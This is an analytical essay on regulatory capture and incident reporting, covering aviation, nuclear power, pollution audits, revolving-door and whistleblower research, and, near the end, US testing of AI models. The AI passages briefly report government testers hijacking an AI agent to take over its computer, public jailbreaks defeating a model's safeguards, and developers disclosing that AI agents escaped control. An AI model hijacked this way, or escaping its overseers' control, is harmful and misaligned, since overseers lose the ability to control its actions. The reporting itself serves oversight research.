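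In an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), the FAA and the airline work closely together under written rules. No FAA inspector can accept a disclosure alone, as one could when Southwest was allowed to keep flying uninspected aircraft. The union's representative can object if the airline blames a mechanic for a bad schedule, and the FAA's representative can object if the airline proposes a cheap fix that won't work. Because the committee knows which airline and airport a report concerns, it can act on local problems.

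The arrangement still depends on trust between the company and its staff. American Airlines and its pilots' union let their programme lapse in 2008 because they could not agree on protection from company discipline. *ASRS* lists further weaknesses of single-company systems. Fear of liability can distort an investigation, and managers may be tempted to suppress information that makes the company look bad. Other airlines learn nothing unless the company passes its reports on, although most of the airlines' programmes support sharing them with NASA.

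### Denmark's change of law

Denmark kept its aviation authority in charge of incident reporting and changed the law instead. The authority had long collected reports from pilots and airlines, but in 1997 the freedom of information act forced it to disclose the contents of some of them. Christensen (2007), who was a director at the authority, writes in *Learning from Incidents* that airlines then reproached it and accident investigators stopped giving it supplementary information. It received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

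Denmark's parliament voted unanimously in 2001 to change the law so that pilots, air traffic controllers and others had to report events that might have affected safety. In return, the aviation authority could not disclose the reports, and nobody could use them to prosecute the person who wrote them. Breaking the confidentiality rule is an offence, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*.

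Over the next two years, reports in the main category, which covers flight operations, rose by more than 75%. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) lists 3,617 reports for 2002. About 24% of them, or roughly 870, concerned air traffic control, and many described kinds of event that nobody had reported before. Danish controllers are often said to have filed about 15 reports in the year before the new law and more than 900 in the year after. The official figures are consistent with the second number. By early 2007, the authority was still receiving about 3,700 reports a year on average.

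The reform introduced a duty to report together with confidentiality and immunity, so the rise in reports after 2001 can't show which mattered most. The fall after 1997 is better evidence for confidentiality, because the main thing that had changed was the risk of publicity. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern in other systems. Those that became confidential received many more reports, and some whose contributors faced exposure in court almost stopped receiving them.

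Denmark also complicates the lesson of the American system, because its controllers were willing to report to their own regulator once the law restricted what the regulator could do with their reports. An intermediary can make a promise of confidentiality believable, but so can a criminal penalty for breaking it.

In exchange, the Danish public lost its right to see the reports under freedom of information law. The authority instead publishes an anonymised annual summary, which until 2003 consisted mainly of statistics. Journalists and passengers who suspect that an airline has a bad record can't check the reports.

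### Findings that stay private

American offshore regulators went further than Denmark. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the new safety bureau arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which has no power over oil companies, to collect confidential reports of near misses. The system, called SafeOCS, opened in 2015. A federal statistics law forbids the statistics bureau to reveal who reported or to let anyone use a report for enforcement, and employees who break it can go to prison. In 2016 the safety bureau began requiring companies to report failures of the equipment that seals a well in an emergency, and had them send those reports to the statistics bureau too.

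A company can therefore be required to report without risking punishment for what it reports. But the safety bureau, which could shut down a rig, sees only combined figures, so it won't learn from SafeOCS if one rig has had three failures in a month.

Nuclear operators do much of the private checking in their industry themselves, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team of its own staff and engineers borrowed from other companies to each American plant. The team watches people work, grades the plant and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO shares the grades with the other chief executives, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance costs. Managers find it hard to mislead these visitors, who run similar plants themselves. The presidential commission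 on Deepwater Horizon thought the oil industry should have an institute like INPO.

INPO does not publish its grades or its reports on individual plants. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but people who lived nearby had no access to its warnings. The plant kept running until the NRC closed it in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room.

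Closeness to the nuclear industry has given the NRC information that the public did not get. INPO gives the NRC some of its reports on events at nuclear plants, on condition that the NRC keeps them confidential. Critical Mass Energy Project, a group founded by Ralph Nader, sued to obtain them. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the NRC could withhold them, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information.

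Analysts choose about 7% of the reports sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for its public online database. *ASRS Database Online* warns that nobody verifies the reports. Outsiders can't easily verify them either, because the names, places and dates they would need are missing. Once NASA has returned the strip that identifies the pilot, it can't ask the pilot further questions.

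### Why a count is ambiguous

A plant may file more reports because it is more dangerous or because it is more candid, so a regulator that sees only the number of reports can misjudge which plant is safer. The invented figures below are for two plants that start with the same number of incidents.

| Plant | Year | Incidents | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 200 | 60% | 120 |
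| South | 1 | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| North | 2 | 150 | 80% | 120 |
| South | 2 | 300 | 10% | 30 |

In the first year, an official who sees only the last column will think South is four times as safe as North. In the second year, she will think nothing has changed, although North has become safer and South much more dangerous. If she sends inspectors to the plant with more reports, its workers will also learn to report less.

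She can estimate the number of incidents better with a second source. Suppose automatic alarms recorded 20 incidents at each plant in the first year, and workers reported 12 of these at North and 3 at South. This suggests reporting rates of 60% and 15%. Dividing each plant's total reports by its rate gives 120 / 0.60 = 200 incidents at North and 30 / 0.15 = 200 at South. The method assumes that workers report incidents with an alarm no more often than those without. If South's workers report 10 of their 20 alarmed incidents because they know they can't hide them, she will estimate a reporting rate of 50% and only 60 incidents. A regulator with close access to a plant is more likely to have such alarm data.

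The Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF) runs an ASAP for smaller operators. Its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events, fewer than in the previous year. ACSF considers the decline an encouraging sign but promises to watch for "Reporting Fatigue". In August 2025, AIN had considered lower participation the more likely explanation, since NASA was still receiving as many reports as ever. ACSF (2026) has since concluded that its data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much the risk has changed.

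Comparing reports of one kind of event with the total can help show whether a fall in reports reflects fewer incidents or less reporting. In autumn 2002 the Danish authority began a campaign against runway incursions, in which an aircraft enters a runway without permission. Private pilots' reports of incursions rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 31, 18 and 9. The early rise probably came from greater awareness. The later fall looks more like a real improvement, because there is no sign that Danish reporting as a whole was dwindling. But private pilots may have tired of reporting that kind of event, and the numbers are small.

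### Complaints to the nuclear regulator

The NRC counts allegations, which are unproven claims of wrongdoing or inadequate safety, mostly from people who work in the industry. It received 268 in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years, it confirmed about 22% of the concerns about reactors.

A high number of allegations to the NRC can be a bad sign even if reporting has become easier. Workers who trust their managers usually go to them first, so when many workers at one plant go to the NRC instead, it suspects that they are afraid to speak up at work. For example, the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* lists 5 allegations at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2022, 4 in 2023, 21 in 2024 and 3 in 2025. The NRC looked into the increase and confirmed that people in the operations department felt discouraged from raising concerns.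 The drop to 3 could mean that the company had restored their confidence or that they had given up on raising concerns, and the table doesn't show which.

Retaliation, which the NRC calls discrimination, was the largest single category of concern in 2024, though several kinds of deliberate wrongdoing combined were more common. Only 41% of the retaliation concerns at reactors included enough facts to support a case. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had confirmed none of the retaliation concerns raised in 2024, but most of the cases that warranted investigation were still open. Of the well-supported cases it had closed, 83% ended because the employee withdrew after the NRC had offered mediation or an investigation. Employees may have withdrawn because they had settled with their employer or because they had lost hope.

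The NRC confirmed a climate of fear at Saint Lucie, but the plant does not appear in the agency's *Reactor Discrimination Allegations by CY Received*, which covers well-supported retaliation complaints from January 2022 to June 2026. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model would predict this, because a threat of retaliation that stops workers from reporting does not have to be carried out.

The number of investigations is also hard to interpret. *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened 90 investigations in fiscal year 2025, 9% more than the year before. Investigations into retaliation also increased but remained well below their pre-pandemic level.

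In 2024, company representatives acting officially for the operators raised 48% of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing, often because the companies were already investigating their own staff. This is more candour than a pessimist would expect, but a company has less to fear from reporting an employee who forged a signature than from reporting a decision by its directors.

### Who should receive reports about AI

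Wei and Heim asked what AI regulators could learn from systems like these. They chose nine American industries with well-established reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. From the literature they drew up seven features in which reporting systems differ, and then classified selected systems in each industry by them:

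- the goal, either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable
- who submits reports and who receives them
- whether the incidents concern safety, security or people's rights
- how far the danger had developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

Wei and Heim found that regulators usually receive the reports that companies must make by law, and often those from the public too. Bodies without enforcement powers usually run the voluntary systems, hoping to learn from the reports. Wei and Heim suggest that AI may need several systems, each with a single goal. They also recommend giving employees, users and outside researchers ways to report, since no single group will know about every kind of harm.

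They do not recommend copying NASA's system. AI developers compete fiercely, have been reluctant to share technical details, and have almost no unions to sit on committees like those in the airlines' programmes. Having an independent body receive reports was not enough on the American railways, where only 23 of about 800 companies joined the scheme NASA runs, and some left because they thought it ineffective.

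Wei and Heim chose industries where reporting was already robust, so their study can't show how often similar systems fail. They also did not weigh costs against benefits. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still treats as unanswered what mandatory reporting should cover and what support voluntary reporting needs beyond that. It adds that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself.

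Few studies have measured whether reporting reduces harm, but Wei and Heim cite one by Kesari (2023). He found that American state laws requiring companies to tell the attorney general about data breaches reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In the states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. Kesari's measure avoids part of the problem with counting reports, because the complaints came from the victims, not the companies.

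## Experiments, statistical studies and staff surveys

Like Kesari, four economists working in the Indian state of Gujarat did not have to rely on what firms reported. They compared pollution auditors' reports with independent measurements and could also change who chose and paid the auditors.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, factories in Gujarat with a high potential for pollution have had to send the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, an audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and sample the smoke and wastewater. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while doing the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about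 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and they chose 233 of them at random for the new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
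- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the readings unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

The other 240 factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers measured pollution at a sample of these factories too, without telling the auditors in advance.

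Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

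The factories under the new rules also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity unless the violation was extreme. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14.

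This experiment is the best causal evidence available on what happens when an assessor depends on the firm it assesses. It assigned factories to the new rules at random, so the two groups should not have differed systematically in any other way. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the factory did not pay them, so the improvement can't be due to the new system attracting more honest auditors.

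The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay would have achieved much without the repeat checks, because auditors could have taken the extra money and kept inventing readings. They also warn that the engineers might have started to collude with auditors if the scheme had lasted longer than two years. The reports became more accurate, but about three in ten factories sent in no audit in the first year, and the new rules made no clear difference to that share.

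The experiment changed the auditors' ties to factories but nothing about the regulator's own staff. It is therefore most relevant to delegated oversight, such as that by Boeing's representatives or the laboratory that tested South Korea's reactor cables, and to AI evaluators who depend on developers for fees or access. It is weaker evidence about a public inspector who has become friendly with a plant manager. Gujarat's regulator seems to have found the results convincing. In 2015 it issued guidelines that required the random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

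### Familiar auditors and inspectors who choose their targets

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had audited the same factory before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. The result on payment is in the same direction as the Gujarat experiment's. Familiarity is harder to assign at random than payment, and a factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed those found on the first, so the result on familiarity needs more caution than those from Gujarat.

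A second experiment in Gujarat by the same four economists, however, found a benefit in letting inspectors use what they know about particular firms. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes how the regulator doubled the rate of inspections at some factories, with the extra visits chosen at random. Compliance improved only slightly. Inspectors who could choose where to go had been finding more of the extreme violators, because they already had some idea which factories were worst. A regulator that gives up discretion to prevent favouritism therefore loses some of the benefit of that knowledge. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's advice to inspect some firms without a report has a similar drawback, because many random visits will be to factories with little to find.

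### The revolving door

Studies of the revolving door have found evidence that the hope of a job in industry can make officials tougher regulators or more lenient ones. An official may build strong cases to show her skill to future employers, such as law firms that want people who know how a regulator builds a case. Or she may go easy on a prospective employer or its clients as a favour.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?*, studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They traced the careers of 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of the lawyers later left for private law firms. As signs of toughness, the researchers used the damages collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the case, and whether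 the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

On average, the lawyers who left for law firms had won larger damages than their colleagues, but did not differ from them in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer for those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm of middling specialisation in this work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. This fits the idea that lawyers were showing off their skill. Abler lawyers might also win more and get better offers, though deHaan and colleagues found no such pattern among those who left for other kinds of firm.

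They also found some signs of favours. On a few measures, enforcement was weaker when the lawyers who later left for specialist firms worked in Washington, close to senior SEC officials, or when the firms they joined already employed many former SEC staff.

The study's main limit is that it covers only cases the SEC has filed, so its data would not include any investigation that a lawyer persuaded her colleagues to drop. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before investigations reached litigation. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive.

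Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked about a million American patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the examiners' later employers, mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. Since about 63 of every 100 applications succeed, this would mean another 8 to 12 grants per 100 applications.

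Tabakovic and Wollmann give several reasons to think that examiners favoured prospective employers, rather than admiring firms for their good applications and then going to work there. The patent office allocates applications within each technical team more or less at random, so examiners can't pick the easy ones. Examiners were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer, where they might equally have looked for work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents granted to a future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were worse.

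Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of this proves an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They also don't recommend banning such moves, because the prospect of a good job later may attract talented examiners and make them work harder.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied executives at American financial firms between 2001 and 2015 who had worked for a regulator. In the quarter after a firm hired one, the firm-specific volatility of its share price fell by about 7.5% of the average, and the firm also borrowed less. The effect did not appear when a firm hired someone from an agency that did not regulate it. This suggests that firms wanted the regulators' expertise because they needed to reduce risk. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lower fines in the two years before and after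 a hire, but their data covered only public enforcement actions. They therefore concluded cautiously that if firms were getting favours in return for jobs, the practice was "not flagrant".

All of these studies concern money or patents. The closest to safety is *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992), a survey of inspectors of Australian nursing homes. (Braithwaite also co-wrote the proposal to add a third party to negotiations between regulators and firms.) They found three separate attitudes that are often lumped together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with nursing homes' problems in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hoping for a job in the industry predicted the other two attitudes, but having come from one did not. Attitudes don't fully determine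 what inspectors do, since an inspector may sympathise with a short-staffed home and still report it.

Officials' industry backgrounds can also matter elsewhere. In *Conflicted Regulators*, Kubic, Toynbee and Silva (2024) point out that agencies often bar new recruits from decisions about their former employers for a time, although there is little evidence on how well this works. They study SEC staff who come from accounting firms and review the filings of companies that those firms audit. The usual bans tend to miss this indirect link. Blumberg, in *Revolving Doors Weaken SEC Oversight*, quotes Toynbee as saying that people from industry know where the risks are, "but they can also be biased". The bias seems to fade over years at the agency, but more slowly than the usual ban of one or two years assumes, according to McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does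 That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?*. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found no difference between SEC trial lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC trial lawyers, in a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers and cases.

The SEC and patent studies may disagree because they examine different kinds of decisions. When an SEC lawyer sues a company, the opposing law firm and the press can see how good she is. A patent examiner's decision attracts little notice, and supervisors mostly approve it without much scrutiny, but the law firm that filed the application benefits immediately from a favourable decision. Under these conditions, an examiner can do the firm a favour at little risk and has little incentive to be tough.

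If that explanation is right, incident reports are at greater risk than lawsuits. Officials usually make small decisions that few people see, such as whether a fault is reportable or whether to phone the company before visiting. A published investigation is more like a lawsuit, because it can make an official's reputation. The revolving door could therefore make a regulator tougher in its public reports but softer in handling the information that leads to them. No study has tested this directly.

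### Who exposes fraud

Statistics on whistleblowers come mostly from financial fraud, where lawsuits leave a public record. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17%, the media for 13%, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%. Industry-specific regulators accounted for 13%, nearly twice the SEC's share. They may have done better because they knew their industries well, which would support the optimistic view of closeness, but they also received information that the SEC did not.

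These figures cover only the frauds that somebody discovered. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same three economists estimated how many stay hidden. They used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors and brought them much closer scrutiny. More old frauds surfaced at these companies than at others, and from the difference the economists estimated that only about a third of frauds normally come to light. Auditors who had known the companies for years had evidently missed a lot, though Andersen's reputation by then makes it a poor guide to auditors in general.

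In 82% of the fraud cases in which an employee came forward and was publicly named, the employee claimed to have been fired, to have quit under pressure or to have lost important responsibilities. This figure rests on a few dozen cases at most and on the employees' own accounts. It also leaves out everyone who told a manager, saw the problem fixed and kept their job, because no fraud case followed. It is therefore better evidence of what happens after a dispute becomes public than of the risk in raising a concern.

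Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, Americans who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers. In health care, where the law matters most because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Fraudulent bills may also be easier for staff to recognise than fraudulent accounts, so the reward might not explain the whole gap.

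Arguments for whistleblower protection more often cite a larger figure, that tips uncover over 40% of fraud. It usually comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, the association's report, put the share at 43% of 1,921 cases. Just over half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips uncovered about 22% of the cases. Fraud examiners supplied the cases from their own work, so they are not a random sample. More importantly, "occupational fraud" means fraud that people commit against the organisation they work for, such as stealing cash or inflating expenses. Employees who report such fraud are usually helping their employer, unlike an engineer who reports that her employer falsified a safety test. The 43% figure does not measure how often such engineers come forward.

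### Rewards, protection and the number of complaints

Since 2011, the SEC has run a programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. In *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, Berger and Lee (2022) compared companies newly exposed to whistleblowers under the programme with companies that already faced similar state laws. They found that accounting fraud became less likely at the newly exposed companies. Like most such studies, this one had to infer fraud from public records, so part of the fall could come from better concealment.

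Whistleblowers seem to help investigators too. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) combined government records of employees' allegations with US enforcement actions over false accounts. When a whistleblower was involved, proceedings started sooner, penalties were higher and guilty executives received longer prison sentences. But employees may be more willing to risk reporting a serious fraud, which would have led to heavy penalties anyway.

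*The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), by Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, is the most useful study for safety. It examined increases in American states' unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly. After these increases, employees sent more complaints about workplace hazards to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. States don't set benefits according to how dangerous one factory is, so fear of dismissal had probably been holding complaints back. In the theory section's worked example, making dismissal less costly to employees raises w, the chance that an employee reveals a fault.

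Stubben and Welch (2020) studied more than a million internal complaints, obtained from a firm that runs hotlines for American companies. They found that companies with more reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Treating a high number of reports as a bad sign would therefore have penalised some of the better companies. However, a company that takes reports seriously probably does other things well too, which may explain part of the difference.

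### What staff tell surveys

Surveys can reach people who were afraid to report anything and who therefore appear in none of the statistics above. But survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, Transocean commissioned a study of safety culture that included the rig's crew. According to the presidential commission, 46% of the crew members surveyed felt that *some of the workforce* feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. Accounts of the disaster often cite this as proof that half the crew feared reprisals, but crew members who were not afraid themselves could have given the same answer if they all knew of one frightened colleague. The reviewers also considered the rig relatively strong in many aspects of safety management.

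Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives in 2016, at the height of the 737 MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "potential undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. Because the pressure was described as "potential", the 39% may include people who felt uncomfortable but resisted, but the 29% were describing their own fears.

FAA staff had similar complaints. In a survey of the agency's aviation safety employees, which it had in draft by February 2020, 49% of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and about 43% thought the FAA delegated too much certification work to industry. These employees saw the relationship from inside, but any whose work the FAA had handed to Boeing also had an interest in saying that it delegated too much.

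The NRC requires power companies to let their employees raise safety concerns, but many of its own staff have not felt safe doing so. In 2002, the year workers found the hole in the Davis-Besse reactor lid, the inspector general surveyed NRC staff, and only a little over half of respondents thought it was safe to speak up in the agency. NRC employees can formally decline to endorse a decision or ask for a review of it. In a 2018 internal study, some who had done so believed it had damaged their appraisals or careers.

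The most informative survey of a regulator's staff, at least in its published detail, covers the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves American medicines and collects fees from the companies that make them. In 2006 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sent a questionnaire to 5,918 FDA scientists and received 997 replies, a response rate of 17%. About 18% of respondents, or at least 170 people, said they had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to exclude or alter information or conclusions in an official scientific document. That would be a serious finding even if nobody else at the agency had the same experience. But because 83% of the scientists did not reply, the survey can't show how common the experience was.

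A staff survey can greatly overstate or understate fear of raising concerns if fearful employees respond at a different rate from their colleagues. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are afraid to raise concerns, so the true figure is 10%. If 40% of them respond because they are angry, but only 10% of the others do, 40 of the 130 replies will come from fearful employees, and fear will appear to affect 31% of staff. If they distrust the survey and only 5% respond, while 30% of the others do, 5 of the 275 replies will come from fearful employees, and fear will appear to affect less than 2% of staff.

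There is little survey evidence on AI developers. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 proposed safety practices to 92 experts, including employees of leading AI companies, and 51 replied. Respondents broadly supported the practices, which included reporting accidents and near misses to the authorities. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies ought to do, but not whether respondents had ever kept quiet about an incident or what happened when they spoke up. Support groups such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which advises people inside AI companies, are well placed to ask those questions. However, the employees they reach probably already have worries, so their surveys would have the first kind of distortion in the example above. A company could survey its entire staff, but employees might not believe their employer's promise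 of anonymity.

### The missing measurements

Hardly any of this research measures both how close a regulator is to a firm and how much the firm's staff report. The Gujarat experiment varied how much auditors depended on the factories they audited, but it measured the accuracy of scheduled readings, which factories had to submit whether or not anything had gone wrong. Studies of the revolving door measure fines, patents and attitudes. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos counted safety complaints, but they studied the effect of changes in the cost of losing a job, not in employees' trust in OSHA.

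Publication has received even less attention. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) studied OSHA's press releases about large penalties. OSHA used a cutoff to decide which penalties to publicise, so he could compare workplaces near those penalised just above it with workplaces near those penalised just below. He estimated that one press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. A regulator that keeps a finding quiet to preserve a good relationship may therefore give up far more compliance elsewhere than it realises. But Johnson did not examine whether firms told OSHA less afterwards, which is what the optimists worry about.

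The rotation of nuclear inspectors would allow a better test. Many resident inspectors leave because they reach the NRC's seven-year limit, not because of anything that happened at the plant. Researchers could compare the months before and after each departure, looking for two effects that could both occur at the same plant. If workers confide in inspectors they know, informal warnings should fall when a new inspector arrives, while automatic alarms continue at the same rate. If the old inspector had become too comfortable, the new one should record violations that had been there for years.

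Such a study needs dozens of plants and decades of records. Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and authorities have received their incident reports for a year or two at most.

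## Ties between AI developers and the bodies that check them

Most official testers of AI models depend on the same few developers for access, but they vary widely in how much they publish.

### The American test centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department in 2023, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, CAISI would reach voluntary agreements with developers and test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It would also guard American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

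These duties come close to a dual mandate, although CAISI has no power to police anyone. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that CAISI now served mainly as the industry's point of contact, whereas the old institute was also supposed to work with academics and civil society. She acknowledged that this tension existed before the institute was renamed, because it had always been part of the Commerce Department.

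The voluntary agreements did uncover faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, and later attacked the released version. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. When the team combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, it could take over the agent's computer in about half of its attempts. Early access helped the team understand the system, as the optimistic view of closeness would predict. But a company loses little by announcing a flaw it has dealt with, and OpenAI presented this case as an example of successful collaboration.

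The American institute had also published unfavourable results itself. In November 2024 it and its British counterpart released a joint evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers reported that publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) worked in most cases. In September 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone could download.

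In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its reports:

- In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward that company.
- In May the Commerce Department deleted the details of CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation.
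- In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.
- In August Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. By then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.
- In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.
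- In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office.

Burns's successor resigned after a few months. The head of the parent institute is now acting director of the centre, which has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### Why the reports stopped

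The centre's ties to developers don't easily explain why the reports stopped when they did. It had depended on voluntary access since 2024 and had published criticism of an American model under that arrangement. Its relationship with the White House changed more recently, about two months before the reports stopped. According to CNA, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months before the October report, which would be around April.

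The administration may still have acted for the industry's benefit. Some critics told the Associated Press they feared the new arrangement would lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to technology companies. But nobody has produced a suppressed finding or a developer's request to suppress one. Carpenter and Moss's test of capture requires evidence that the industry acted to bring about the change, and that evidence is missing here. OpenAI's request for more support counts against capture, although a company might well prefer a well-funded tester it works with voluntarily to a regulator that can fine it.

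A small budget and the lack of a permanent director could explain why the centre published fewer reports, but not why the administration told it to publish none. A more plausible explanation is that the administration wanted to keep the findings secret for security reasons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for executive discretion. An official who withholds a report because it describes how to attack a power grid may not be trying to protect the model's developer. Congress could settle part of the question by obtaining the unpublished reports. If most of them were favourable, the administration probably didn't withhold them to spare developers embarrassment.

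Supporters of moving CAISI to the White House argue that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Recent events give them some support. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days before it went offline, but Transformer reports that the test had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among people with access to the president. A White House official told The Information that the centre's leaders were moved because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Testers who work closer to the decision-makers may get a better hearing. That would give the president better information, but the public might not see it.

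### Voluntary promises

The administration's June 2026 order on testing models before release relies on developers' cooperation. CAISSI is part of the government's testing framework, but no developer or official is legally required to act on its findings.

In September, after several developers disclosed that their AI agents had escaped control, President Trump asked the industry for "tremendous self-policing". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

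The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies. No official has said whether a developer would fulfil the pledge if, for example, it hired an assessor for six weeks to study one narrow question and kept the right to approve the report, or who would decide. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators.

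### Moves between government and industry

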